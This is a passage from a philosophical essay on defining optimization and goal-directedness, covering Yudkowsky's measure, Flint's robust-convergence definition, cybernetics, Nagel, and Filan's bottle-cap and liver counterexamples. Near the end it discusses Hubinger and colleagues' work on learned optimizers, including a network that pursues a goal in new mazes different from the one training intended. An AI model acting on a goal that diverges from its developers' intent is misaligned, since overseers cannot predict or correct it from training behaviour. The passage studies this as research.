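Even repeated success doesn't rule out luck. Suppose a man always presses button 7 because it is his lucky number, and button 7 happens to produce the best outcome. He scores 20 bits every time he presses it. His luck shows only if we ask how he would have done had the buttons been wired differently. (We can assume that the woman's list would have been correct for any wiring.)

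| Presser | Score of one press | Average with this wiring | Average over all wirings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses blindly and happens to get the best outcome | 20 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Always presses button 7, which happens to be best | 20 | 20 | 1.44 |
| Looks up the best button on the list | 20 | 20 | 20 |

In the case of Mathema's broken calculator, we faced a similar question about what to hold fixed. Expected optimization power excludes luck only if we average over the circumstances in which the luck could have failed. If we hold the wiring fixed, the man who likes the number 7 looks as competent as the woman with the list.

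The average can also favour gambling. Suppose three prizes, worth £0, £3 and £4, are equally likely. Choosing a certain £3 scores 0.58 bits. Tossing a coin between £0 and £4 scores 0.79 bits on average, although it is worth only £2 on average. This can happen because the measure ranks the prizes but ignores how much better one is than another. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to account for the sizes of these differences, but their version had a worse fault. Adding a terrible outcome to the list could reduce a system's score almost to nothing, even if that outcome had no chance of happening.

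A more recent measure, from Chattopadhyay's *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026), compares probabilities directly. Chattopadhyay observes that rarity alone can't indicate intelligence, since random noise also produces improbable events. The measure therefore uses a set of outcomes that are rare but valid, meaning that they satisfy the task's constraints, and calculates how much more probable the system makes them than a passive baseline does. If the system raises their probability from a baseline of δ to *p*, the score is (*p* − δ)/δ. With a blind press as the baseline and the best outcome as the target, a blind presser scores zero even when she succeeds, while the woman with the list scores 1,048,575.

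### The best possible world or a taco

Averaging does not solve a different problem, which a reader raised in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. Suppose there are two buttons next to each other, one that produces the best possible world by your standards and one that produces a taco. If we count all possible worlds equally, pressing the first button scores enormously higher than pressing the second, even though it is no harder to do.

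The objection is that the score depends on the state you reach and not on how you reached it. It applies even when luck plays no part, since you may know exactly what each button does. Beth's goal from a yard out was similar, because it was her own doing but took little skill.

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as *efficient* optimization and suggests measuring it by dividing optimization power by the resources used. Dividing by the number of presses distinguishes the woman with the list from another rival, who presses buttons blindly until she gets the best outcome. The rival always scores 20 bits in the end, but she needs more than half a million presses on average if she never repeats a button. This doesn't help with the taco, because each of those two buttons takes one press.

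A better reply is that we shouldn't count all possible worlds equally. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel use a *default distribution*, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system does nothing or takes some default action. P in Yudkowsky's formula then becomes the default probability of an outcome at least this good. Yudkowsky had also said that the score is relative to the probabilities without optimization, though counting outcomes is the simplest case.

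Another reader shows why we need a default. Suppose we rank a world in which the laws of physics hold above a vast number of worlds in which they break. If we count these worlds equally, anything that prefers the first looks like a very strong optimizer. But the laws of physics would have held anyway, so with a sensible default the score is about zero.

A third participant gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the room had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, the robot scores 11 bits by tidying it. The more confident we are that the room would have stayed untidy, the more credit the robot gets. We could estimate this chance by setting up the same messy room with and without the robot.

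The two-button case has at least two reasonable defaults. If the default is that nobody presses anything, and the best possible world has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ under that default, the press scores 100 bits. If the default is pressing one of the two buttons at random, that world has a probability of 1/2, so the press scores 1 bit, and getting the taco scores 0. The first figure measures how much the press changed the world, and the second measures how much the choice of button mattered.

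The second figure seems closer to the presser's competence. Most of the other 99 bits should presumably be credited to whoever built the button, although dividing credit between the parts of a system raises problems that Daniel Filan has used to criticize definitions of optimization. The reader who proposed the example thinks finding the right default is essentially the whole problem. This may be too pessimistic, since an experiment can supply a default for the robot, but the experimenter still has to decide what to put in the robot's place. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026), which measures the value of AI systems' components in bits, likewise requires researchers who compare different tasks to report the distribution they used.

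Earlier in the same discussion, Garrett Baker had objected to Yudkowsky's measure because the more we learn about how an agent works, the less surprising its successes become, and so the less optimized they would seem. Alex Altair, who also works on defining optimization, replied that the score measures surprise relative to a prior (a set of beliefs held in advance) in which there is no optimizer. Learning that there is an optimizer makes its success less surprising to us, but it doesn't change that prior, so the score stays the same.

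This is a good answer to Baker, and it also makes sense of the blind press. Getting the best outcome by accident is surprising, and 20 bits correctly measures that surprise but not competence. The answer doesn't settle the taco case, because how surprising the best possible world would be depends on whether the prior includes the button.

Altair also compares the score to length, which measures how big an object is without defining what an object is. He defines optimization itself as a system's state moving up an ordering. By that definition, even a lucky button press that improves the world seems to count as optimization, so the score would measure something that need not involve competence.

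### A coin that always lands heads

A coin with two heads raises the opposite difficulty, since it succeeds without luck. If we prefer heads and compare it with a fair coin, 20 flips score 20 bits every time. Its expected optimization power is therefore as high as that of the woman with the list, but nobody would say the coin is competent at landing heads or is trying to.

Yudkowsky anticipated the case of a coin that always lands heads. He says we don't need to suppose that the coin wants to land heads, because we can just say that it always does. Describing something in terms of goals is worthwhile only if there is no better description that leaves goals out. There is also a better description of the man who always presses button 7, since we can predict everything he does from "he always presses button 7".

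His other safeguard is that positing an optimizer must improve our predictions by more bits than it takes to state the hypothesis. Suppose a fair coin gives a random-looking sequence of 30 heads and tails. We could say that some mind wanted exactly that sequence, which would give the mind a score of 30 bits. But it takes 30 bits to specify the sequence, so we have gained nothing. If the next 30 flips gave the same sequence, the hypothesis would start to give a net gain in prediction.

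The lucky guesser fails this test. If we thought she knew the buttons, we would expect her next press to have another excellent outcome, but there is an even chance that it will score less than 1 bit. By contrast, it was useful to think of the chess computer Deep Blue as trying to win, because a weaker player could then predict that it would win without being able to predict its moves. To predict where billiard balls will stop, we normally have to work out every collision.

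MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn a similar idea into a measure. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a thing when this helps us predict it. They measure how much better we predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a certain goal, more or less competently, than by supposing that it chooses at random. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit, one that does so 80% of the time scores about 0.28, and one that chooses at random scores zero, even when it finds the cheese.

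On this measure, the blind presser scores zero and the woman with the list scores 20 bits. Someone who always found the *worst* button would also score 20 bits, because failing that consistently is no accident either. But the measure excludes only random success. If we treat each flip of the two-headed coin as a choice, we can predict every flip by supposing that the coin aims at heads, so it gets the highest possible score. We still need Yudkowsky's requirement that no simpler description do as well.

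That demand makes optimization depend partly on the observer, as Yudkowsky accepts. A sufficiently powerful mind could predict a person by modelling her brain, without referring to her goals. Competence in Sosa's sense doesn't depend on the observer in this way, since an archer doesn't become less skilled when somebody learns to predict her muscle movements.

Yudkowsky adds that positing an optimizer is most useful when we can disturb a system enough to spoil our predictions of its intermediate steps but not of where it will end up. He treats this robustness as a reason to call the system an optimizer, whereas Flint defines an optimizing system by robustness rather than improbability.

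## A ball in a valley, and optimization defined as robust convergence

The woman who blindly pressed the best of a million buttons would probably have got a worse outcome if her hand had started an inch to the left. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, builds his definition on this kind of difference. A system is an optimizing system if it meets three conditions:

1. It tends to end up in one of a certain set of states, the *target set*.
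2. It does so from any state in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*.
3. It keeps tending towards the same target set despite *perturbations*, which are changes that something imposes on it while it is running.

Suppose we seal a team of builders in a large chamber with food, bricks, a blueprint and a good reason to build the house. Wherever the bricks start, the chamber will tend towards a state containing a house that matches the blueprint. If an intruder removes a wall, the builders will rebuild it. They can't recover from every disturbance, since scrambling every atom in the chamber would leave no builders to do the repairs.

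The optimizing system here is the whole chamber, including the bricks. Yudkowsky's measure starts from an agent's preferences, but Flint doesn't assume that we can divide the world into an optimizer and what it optimizes.

The blind button press fails the test because it has no tendency towards the best outcome. The man who always presses button 7 is a harder case. If someone knocks his hand aside, he reaches for button 7 again, so he and the wall of buttons do tend towards the best outcome despite that disturbance, but they would not if someone rewired the wall. The woman with the list could cope with both disturbances. Flint's definition therefore excludes luck only with respect to the changes we require the system to withstand.

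### A program that finds the square root of two

Flint's first example is a computer program that finds √2 by *gradient descent*, a method that looks for the lowest point of a curve by repeatedly stepping downhill. The curve is y = (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2 and positive everywhere else. Its slope at x is 4x(x² − 2). The program multiplies this slope by a small number, the step size, and subtracts the result from its current estimate. With a step size of 0.05, the rule is

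new x = x − 0.05 × 4x(x² − 2) = x(1.4 − 0.2x²).

Starting from an estimate of 1, the program produces 1.2, 1.334, 1.393, 1.410 and 1.413. Once the estimate is near √2 (about 1.414), each step removes about four-fifths of the remaining error.

Suppose that when the estimate reaches 1.393, someone overwrites it with 2. The next estimate is 1.2, and the program then repeats the same numbers as before as it converges to √2. The interference delays the program by three steps but doesn't change the answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote a variable they were using.

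Flint says that the first estimate can be any number whatsoever, but this is a mistake.

| First estimate | Next three estimates | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2, 1.334, 1.393 | √2 |
| 2 | 1.2, 1.334, 1.393 | √2 |
| −1 | −1.2, −1.334, −1.393 | −√2 |
| 3 | −1.2, −1.334, −1.393 | −√2 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | stays at 0 |
| 4 | −7.2, 64.6, about −54,000 | none |

Every start between 0 and √7 (about 2.65) leads to √2, and the corresponding negative starts lead to −√2. At 0 the curve has a small peak, where the slope is zero, so the program doesn't move. Between √7 and √12 (about 3.46) the program jumps across zero at least once and may end at either root. Beyond √12, each jump is larger than the last. With Flint's own step size of 0.001, this happens only beyond about 22.4.

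The mistake doesn't invalidate the definition, because Flint says elsewhere that every basin has an edge. But the example shows that we have to choose a target set before we can say how robust a system is. Overwriting the program's estimate with −1 makes it fail if the target set contains only √2, but not if it contains both roots.

### Billiard balls, a satellite and a robot

Flint gives two examples of systems that do not optimize. The first is a table of moving billiard balls. If someone shifts one ball slightly, the later collisions go differently, and the balls stop in quite different places. The second is a satellite, which moves into a slightly different orbit if something pushes it and has no tendency to go back. (Later in the essay he mentions a satellite as an example of a system that settles into a stable loop, but his first verdict is the right one for an ideal orbit.)

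The billiard table is a less clear example than it seems. The balls always stop somewhere, and nudging one changes only where they stop. If the target set is every arrangement in which all the balls are still, it is a tiny part of all the possible combinations of position and speed, so the table seems to qualify as an optimizing system. Flint reaches the opposite conclusion by assuming that the target must be a narrower set of positions.

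Flint counts a ball in a valley as an optimizing system. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, and if somebody kicks it partway back up, it rolls down again. He then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If someone puts a fence across the slope, the ball alone will stop at the fence, but the robot can lift it over. The robot makes the system more robust, which Flint treats as a stronger degree of optimization rather than a different kind of thing. The robot also adds new weaknesses, since changing a single bit of its memory might disable it or make it carry the ball to the highest point instead.

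Flint proposes three measures for comparing optimizing systems:

- *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be. A self-driving car can still reach its destination if someone moves it to another part of the road, but perhaps not if someone alters a critical piece of its software.
- *Duality* is how far we can separate a part that does the optimizing from a part that it acts on. We can easily separate the robot from the ball. We can't do this with a tree, which may grow a whole new trunk if someone cuts it down to the base.
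- *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target while leaving it an optimizing system. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot take the ball somewhere else, but no such change would make a ball roll to a new place by itself. A tree is in between, because one would have to change the DNA in all its cells to give its leaves a new shape.

We can use these measures to compare the cellar and the cabinet, which both keep wine at 12°C. Both recover if somebody leaves the door open, so both are optimizing systems. The cabinet is far more retargetable, because its owner can change the temperature to 8°C by turning a dial. It is also more dualistic, because we can point to the thermostat and compressor as the parts that control the temperature. But the cellar may be more robust, since it still works in a power cut. On this definition, the cellar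 is as genuine an optimizer as the cabinet, and robustness doesn't explain what seems special about the cabinet.

### Too many optimizing systems

In mathematics, an *attractor* is a set of states that a system tends towards from all nearby states. Flint acknowledges that his optimizing systems have attractors. But attractors are very common. If you heat one end of an iron bar and leave it alone, the heat spreads until the whole bar is the same temperature, but it would be odd to say that the bar is optimizing.

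The research group Dovetail accepts this consequence in its notes *Defining optimization*. The group counts attractors as optimizers, though boring ones, and calls the class that interests it more "agents". It also says the field does not yet have an accepted formal definition of an optimizing system. Its position is consistent, but it means a thing can optimize without being competent at anything in the ordinary sense.

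A reviewer of Flint's essay thinks its definition of optimization leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing which one it is in, whereas a ball can only do well in a valley. The reviewer also worries about people who study the dangers of AI treating their subject as the dangers of optimization. The subject would then include pandemics, because bacteria optimize for infection, and runaway global warming, because the climate is then optimizing for higher temperatures. These problems need quite different solutions.

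The definition excludes some attractors, because the target set has to be smaller than the basin. The universe tends towards maximum disorder, but nearly all possible arrangements of its matter are close to that state. Flint concludes that the universe is not an optimizing system, or is at most an extremely weak one.

Applied consistently, this reasoning seems to exclude too much. Almost all ways of distributing the iron bar's energy among its atoms give it a nearly even temperature. The bar reaches a small target only if we describe it by the temperature at each point and ignore the individual atoms. The same is true of the ball. By the time it stops at the bottom, friction has turned its energy into heat, and the atoms of a slightly warmer valley can be arranged in more ways. If we count arrangements of atoms, the target set is larger than the set of states the ball started from.

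Flint can reply that a system may converge in some respects and not in others, and that the relevant one here is the ball's position. This is sensible, and the reviewer notes that such attractors are standard in mathematics. But it means that whether something optimizes depends on which variables we use to describe it.

The choice of variables also makes it easy to enlarge a basin. If we add 30 switches to any program and have it turn them all off at every step, there are about a billion times as many starting states, but the target set is no larger, because all the switches are off in it. The program now seems to be a far more powerful optimizer, although its real task is no harder.

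One could require the simplest description that fits the system, but people may disagree about which description is simplest. Flint insists that we always analyse a physical system, which at least prevents anyone from adding switches on paper. But an engineer could still build the switches, and the machine would then be very reliable at turning them off. The relative size of the basin measures how much variation a system removes, but not how difficult it was to remove. Optimization power had the same weakness in the example where one button produced a taco and another produced the best possible world.

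The size requirement can also exclude things that look like optimizers. Suppose a very capable machine guards a chess position and will do anything to prevent a disturbance, but does nothing once a piece has moved. Its basin is no larger than its target set, so it doesn't count as an optimizer under the definition. Somebody who wants to travel as fast as possible presents a second problem. She has no obvious target set, because she would always prefer to go faster. We could avoid this second problem by ranking the states, as Yudkowsky does, instead of dividing them into targets and the rest.

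A less serious worry is that no physical system stays in its target set forever. The builders' food runs out, and the house eventually decays. Flint suggests either assuming a supply of power or asking only what the system does up to a certain time. Dovetail's notes similarly treat optimization as possibly temporary.

### Disturbances along the way

The reviewer also argues that the third part of the definition, about perturbations, is redundant. If a perturbation leaves the system inside its basin, the system will still reach the target, because that is what being in the basin means. If the perturbation pushes the system out of the basin, the definition doesn't require anything of it.

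Suppose a robot has to push a ball to a mark on a level floor. It looks at the ball once, works out the push needed, switches off its camera and pushes. It succeeds wherever the ball starts. But if a child moves the ball during the push, the robot still carries out its plan and the ball ends up in the wrong place.

If we vary only the ball's position before the robot starts, this system has a wide basin, and we need the perturbation clause to exclude the system. But we could also consider every joint state of the robot and ball, such as the robot being halfway through its plan with the ball two feet to the left of where it should be. That state is outside the basin, so a complete description of the basin already includes what the clause was supposed to add. The reviewer is right in principle, although the clause is a useful reminder not to look only at starting states.

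A program that finds √2 by algebra raises a similar difficulty. It calculates the slope of the curve, 4x(x² − 2), sets this equal to zero and solves for the positive root. It has no first estimate to converge from, and if someone altered the algebra halfway through, it would give a wrong answer. But it seems arbitrary to count gradient descent as optimization and exclude this program.

One reply is that the system is the whole computer. Before the program runs, the memory cell reserved for the answer could contain anything, and afterwards it contains √2. But a program that only stores 1.414 in that cell would meet the same standard. To distinguish the two programs, we have to change the problem. If we replace the curve with (x² − 3)², the algebra program finds √3, while the other still stores 1.414. This is the same kind of test as rewiring the buttons.

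### Eaters and gliders

In 2021, Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar tried to make Flint's terms exact by applying them to the Game of Life, an artificial world invented by the mathematician John Conway. It is an endless grid of squares, each either alive or dead. At every step, fixed rules determine each square's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours.

In their definition, a pattern *p* is robust for a property P within a set of surroundings C if and only if, for every *c* in C, the grid that starts with *p* placed in *c* eventually has P. The basin of attraction of *p* for P is the largest set C for which this is true.

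One of their examples is a pattern called an eater. If a glider, which is a small travelling pattern, hits an eater along the right path, the glider disappears and the eater recovers its shape. Like the ball in the valley, the eater ends in the same state from a variety of starts. The glider is more like the satellite, because a collision can send it in a new direction and it does not return to its old path.

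This version has no separate clause about perturbations. A later disturbance, such as a glider that will hit the pattern after a hundred steps, is part of the surroundings at the start. The definition therefore supports the reviewer's argument, at least for disturbances that can arise inside the system.

Even in such a simple world, it was hard to keep out trivial cases. Krakovna and Kumar at first counted the empty grid as an optimizing system, because it becomes empty again if someone adds one or two live squares. They dropped the example after noticing that stray squares also die out in the empty space around any finite pattern, so every finite pattern would qualify. They also left open how to measure the size of a set of patterns, so we can't tell from their definitions when a target is small.

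They suggest that robustness and retargetability may conflict. One can build a working computer in the Game of Life and give it a new target by changing its input. But if its surroundings happen to change the input, it will miss its original target. The wine cabinet has the same problem, since a child who plays with the dial can spoil the wine, whereas nobody can retarget the cellar by accident.

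### Torpedoes and feedback

Flint's idea goes back at least to the 1940s, when the founders of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, wanted to explain purpose without mentioning minds. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation in space or time to another object or event.

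They argue that some machines are not purposeful in this sense. Engineers design a roulette wheel so that it won't favour any result. A clock is useful to us, but its movement has no final condition. A gun can hit a target, but someone can also fire it at random. By contrast, a torpedo that seeks out its target has a purpose of its own.

The torpedo does this by *negative feedback*, in which the remaining error controls the machine's next action so that the error shrinks. Gradient descent is similar, because the program makes smaller corrections as it approaches the root. Feedback can also fail as the program did when it started from 4. If a machine following a light swings too far to one side, it gets a stronger signal to turn back, and its swings may grow until it misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this with patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain.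 When such a patient lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth, and the water spills.

Some purposeful behaviour is too fast for feedback. Once a snake starts to strike at a frog, it gets no more information about the frog, like the robot that looked only once. Rosenblueth and colleagues count the strike as purposeful, although they also say that reaching a goal requires some signal from it at some time.

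Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected to most of this. The 1943 paper had defined behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, and Taylor pointed out that a still object would then be behaving whenever other things moved around it. He also thought it was difficult to identify a lifeless thing's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

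In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor had objected to almost everything in their earlier paper. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes a part of their reply about a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They ask what difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sensors and controls were driving it instead of a person.

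It may make no difference to how we describe the car's movements, but this doesn't fully answer Taylor. The car also burns petrol and gets closer to the end of the road, but we don't consider either to be its goal, partly because we know what a murderous driver would want. Flint has a milder version of the same problem, since we can't tell from the billiard balls' motion whether the target should be a particular arrangement or just stillness.

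### Persistence, plasticity and a marble in a bowl

Later philosophers tried to describe goal-directed behaviour without relying on signals from the goal. The best-known accounts are by Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, summarizes their shared idea in two definitions:

- A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if and only if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal routes.
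- A system is *persistent* with respect to an outcome if and only if, when disturbances within a certain range occur, it makes compensating changes that keep it on course for the outcome.

A falcon in a field is plastic with respect to catching prey, because it heads for the prey from wherever it is. It is also persistent, because it changes course if the prey moves or a tree is in the way. Plasticity is very close to having a broad basin of attraction, and persistence is close to Flint's condition about perturbations.

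These philosophers were interested in what a system can do now, not in how it came to be that way. According to Tugby, a machine that formed by accident could still be goal-directed if it had the right organization. This kind of luck is as harmless as the luck of the woman who won an encyclopedia in a raffle, because a lucky origin doesn't make later successes lucky.

Unlike Flint, Nagel wanted to exclude the ball in the valley. He added a third condition, *orthogonality*, which he took from Sommerhoff. It requires the variables that together produce the outcome to be independent, so that the value of one at a given moment doesn't by itself fix the value of another. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds the condition somewhat obscure, but explains that it is meant to exclude things that follow from simple physical law, such as a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. The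 marble fails the condition because its position on the side of the bowl fixes the force that pulls it back.

Nagel's own example of a goal-directed process is the human body keeping the water content of the blood at about 90%. The amount of water in a person's blood and the rate at which the kidneys remove it could vary separately, but they match because of how the body is organized.

This condition seems to separate the cellar from the cabinet. The difference in temperature between the cellar's air and the surrounding rock determines how heat flows between them. The cabinet's compressor could run at any temperature, for example if it were wired badly. It runs when the wine is too warm only because the thermostat connects it to the wine's temperature.

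But the separation depends on what we hold fixed. Given the cabinet's actual wiring, the temperature determines whether the compressor runs, just as the marble's position determines the force on it. If we can imagine different wiring, we can presumably also imagine a differently shaped bowl, in which a marble at the same spot would roll the other way. Nagel needs a reason to treat the wiring as organization and the shape of the bowl as mere physics. Flint's measure of retargetability captures part of this contrast without requiring a sharp line, since turning a dial is much easier than reshaping a bowl.

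The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process in a living thing is goal-directed if an evolved program, such as a set of instructions in DNA, guides it towards an endpoint. Nagel objected that the knee-jerk reflex is programmed but has no goal, and that we judge whether something has a goal by watching it, not by inspecting its program. Okasha rightly replies to the second objection that how we can tell whether a process has a goal is a different question from what gives it one. The first objection is better, and it applies to machines as well, since the program that only stores 1.414 has no goal.

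Okasha also questions an assumption Mayr and Nagel shared, that we already know which things are goal-directed and only need a definition that fits them. People may project goals onto some of these things. If so, the disagreement about marbles and cellars might have no correct answer.

### A cat at an empty mousehole

All these accounts have trouble with failed attempts. The philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole, but no mouse comes out. The cat seems to be trying to catch a mouse, even though there may be no mouse to send it signals and it doesn't reach any goal by any route.

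We could say that behaviour can have a goal it never reaches, but then we would have to decide which goal it has. Scheffler noted that the cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared. Its crouching fits both goals equally well.

A natural answer is that the cat is trying to catch a mouse if and only if it would have caught one, adapting to obstacles as necessary, had a mouse appeared. Tugby thinks this is probably the best hope for anyone who wants to define goals in terms of behaviour, but gives two kinds of counterexample. In one, the cat's owner would have offered it some salmon as soon as a mouse appeared, and the cat would have forgotten the mouse, although catching a mouse was its goal until then. In the other, a bird of prey tries to kill its victims but always just wounds them because its aim is poor, so wounding looks like its goal.

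It doesn't help to add that the cat would have caught the mouse if there had been no obstacles. Nobody could list all the possible obstacles, and if an obstacle is anything that prevents the catch, the added claim is true by definition.

Tugby shows that philosophers met the same difficulties when they tried to define dispositions such as fragility. David Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that makes an annoying noise when struck. Someone nearby hates the noise so much that he would tear the dish apart if he heard it. The dish would therefore break if struck, yet it isn't fragile. An outside agent produces the result one would expect from a disposition, as with the falling wine glass in Turri's example.

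Partly because of such cases, many philosophers now treat dispositions as real properties that explain what a thing would do, instead of defining them by what it would do. Tugby suggests we might treat goal-directedness the same way. This would avoid the counterexamples but, like taking manifestation as primitive, it helps us little with a disputed case such as the cellar.

Flint doesn't need to say what the cat is trying to do, because he defines optimizing systems, not goals or attempts. His definition applies to the cat together with its surroundings. A house without mice has no tendency to reach a state in which the cat has caught one, so with respect to catching mice, it is no more an optimizing system with the cat than without it. In Sosa's terms, the cat may have the seat and shape of a competence to catch mice, but it is in the wrong situation. Flint's definition always includes the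 situation, so we can't use it to credit the cat with a skill it has no chance to use.

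## A bottle cap and a liver, and which part does the optimizing

Flint's definition covers the cat together with its house, but we often want to know about one part of a system. For example, a programmer who has trained a robot's controller may want to know whether the controller itself is optimizing anything.

An obvious way to find out which part does the optimizing is to compare the world with how it would be without that part. Under what we can call the absence-or-scrambling definition, a system S optimizes a quantity G if and only if G is much higher than it would be if S didn't exist or had its parts scrambled at random. This is close to Yudkowsky's measure with a default distribution, which scored the tidying robot by how unlikely a tidy room was without it. The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan argued against such definitions in 2018 and returned to them in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples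 for definitions of optimization* (2024).

### Water in a bottle and money in the bank

Filan's first counterexample, which he owes largely to Abram Demski, is the cap on a bottle of water. If the cap were missing or had a hole in it, the water would evaporate, or spill if the bottle fell over. The bottle holds far more water with the cap intact, so by the absence-or-scrambling definition the cap optimizes for keeping the water in. But the cap is just a rigid object, designed by someone who wanted the water to stay there.

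Yudkowsky can deal with the cap as he dealt with the coin that always lands heads. We can describe it more simply as a rigid object of a certain shape, so we don't need to call it an optimizer. Filan therefore doesn't find the example very compelling, although he is uncomfortable with this reply. He thinks a program should still count as an optimizer even though it might fall short of the best result in complicated ways that we can easily predict from its source code. For instance, we could calculate every estimate made by the program that found √2, but it was still performing gradient descent.

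His second example is his own liver, a stronger case because it has no short description. If the liver were missing or behaved very differently, he would die and stop earning, so his bank balance would be much lower. Given how the rest of his body works, it is also hard to imagine his liver doing anything else that would make him much richer. Yet it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimizing his bank balance. It is better to say that it breaks down various substances, makes proteins and produces chemicals needed for digestion.

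Filan thinks the list of functions is the better description, even though it describes the liver's behaviour less precisely. He seems to mean that an organ devoted to his income would have to do almost exactly what his liver does, whereas the list leaves out most of the details. If so, we can't choose between the two descriptions just by asking which predicts more.

In a later comment, he said that a liver should count as an optimizer because it performs its tasks fairly reliably and helps keep the body's condition steady. He denies only that it optimizes his income. Similarly, an archer might miss every target without her glasses, but her optician is competent at making glasses, not at archery.

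### Looking for a search inside

Filan suggests that a better definition would refer to how a system works internally. He regards gradient ascent, the uphill version of gradient descent, as an optimization algorithm because he can tell that each step slightly improves the quantity it is meant to increase. A bottle cap has no process that makes such stepwise improvements, and a liver has none that makes them to a bank balance.

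Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, propose a definition of this type. A system is an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function (a rule that gives each option a score) that is explicitly represented within the system. The bottle cap's designer was an optimizer because they searched through possible tools for one that would hold water in, but the cap is only the product of that search.

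They make the same distinction for neural networks, the trained programs behind most modern AI. An image classifier is trained to make few errors, but it does not usually search for anything. A network that predicted the results of several plans and chose the best would be an optimizer.

Hubinger defended this approach in an interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021). Suppose we train a network to reach the end of small mazes that always have a green arrow at the end. We then put it in larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. A network that learned to reach the end and one that learned to reach the arrow would now go to different places, though they behaved identically in training. Hubinger argued that to predict which network we will get, we have to know what sort of internal mechanism training favours.

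Filan pointed out that training selects mostly for behaviour, and that people could say very little about the internals of neural networks. So it might be easier to predict that training will produce networks that *behave* like optimizers. Hubinger agreed about how training works but thought this made the problem worse, because good behaviour in training is compatible with either goal.

The mazes show that behaviour in training isn't enough to tell the two networks apart. But a definition that considered behaviour in every maze, including those with the arrow in the middle, would distinguish them without mentioning their internals, just as rewiring the buttons exposed the man who always pressed button 7. Hubinger has given a good reason to look inside a system when we can't run all these tests, but he hasn't shown that optimization consists in having certain internals.

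Requiring a search also seems too strict. A wine cabinet doesn't compare the results of switching its compressor on and leaving it off, so it would be no more of an optimizer than the cellar. Hubinger and colleagues count humans as optimizers, but one critic doubts that any part of the brain explicitly encodes an objective function. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

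The presence of a search also doesn't show that a success came from it. Suppose a chess machine finds a winning move but its arm slips, and it plays the move only because a child bumps the table. The move is then due to the child, just as the cool wine in the cabinet with the jammed compressor was due to a draught. We can use an internal definition to establish that a system has something like the seat of a competence, but we would still need something like Sosa's idea of manifestation to credit a particular success to that competence.

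A reader of Filan's essay suggested a less demanding internal test. An optimizer must sense the state of something, have at least two ways of affecting it, and connect its sensing to its actions so that some quantity tends to rise. The wine cabinet passes, while the cap fails because it senses nothing and the liver fails because it responds to the blood but not to the bank account. All three results seem right, but the reader noticed that a bubble might also qualify, as an optimizer for finding low pressure, if we said that it had the "option" of moving another way. Nagel had the same problem with the marble in the bowl.

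### A bottle cap that fights back

A different repair to the definition is to count the circumstances in which a part would still do its job, whatever is inside it. Another reader imagined a superintelligent bottle cap dedicated to staying on its bottle, with mechanical arms and the means to manufacture whatever it needs. We could not expect to get it off. An ordinary cap stays on in far fewer circumstances, especially if somebody is trying to remove it.

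This is similar to Flint's idea of robustness, but applied to a part of a system instead of the whole. It also plausibly implies that Filan's liver isn't optimizing his bank balance, since the liver supports his income only while the rest of him is earning it. If Filan lost his job, he would presumably look for another, but his liver would go on treating his blood as before while his balance fell.

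It is hard to decide how to count the circumstances. One reply to the proposal was that boulders outperform people at some tasks in most of the circumstances likely to arise. If the task is to stay at a certain spot on a mountain, for example, a boulder will last through winters that would drive away any human guard. The guard does better only if we give enough weight to unusual threats, such as a crew arriving with a crane. To call the guard the real optimizer, we have to decide how much those threats matter, which is hard to do without already having a view about boulders and guards.

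### Income, health and blood

A third group of repairs keeps the comparison with what would happen if the object were absent, but weakens the conclusion. The cap came from human design and the liver from evolution, and both processes resemble optimization. Perhaps a thing that greatly raises some quantity is either an optimizer of that quantity or downstream of one, as the cap is downstream of its designer.

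Filan replied that his liver would then be downstream of an optimizer of his income. Natural selection, or even the Earth's crust, would be downstream of an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be far fewer hotels without it. The reader who had proposed the repair answered that the optimizer must also be among the causes of the thing. This excludes the Earth's crust, because no hotel company helped to make it. It also excludes the liver, provided we don't regard evolution as optimizing income. But applying this test requires already knowing which things are optimizers and what they optimize, so the repair can't define "optimizer".

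The proposer also suggested considering how the liver has its effect. The liver affects its owner's income through his health, and if something else kept him equally healthy, his income would presumably be the same. It is therefore better to call the liver an optimizer of health than of income.

This works well, but it gives no reason to stop at health. The liver affects health through the blood, and it affects the blood through chemical reactions in liver cells. If the nearer goal is always better, we can only say that a thing optimizes its own exact physical effects.

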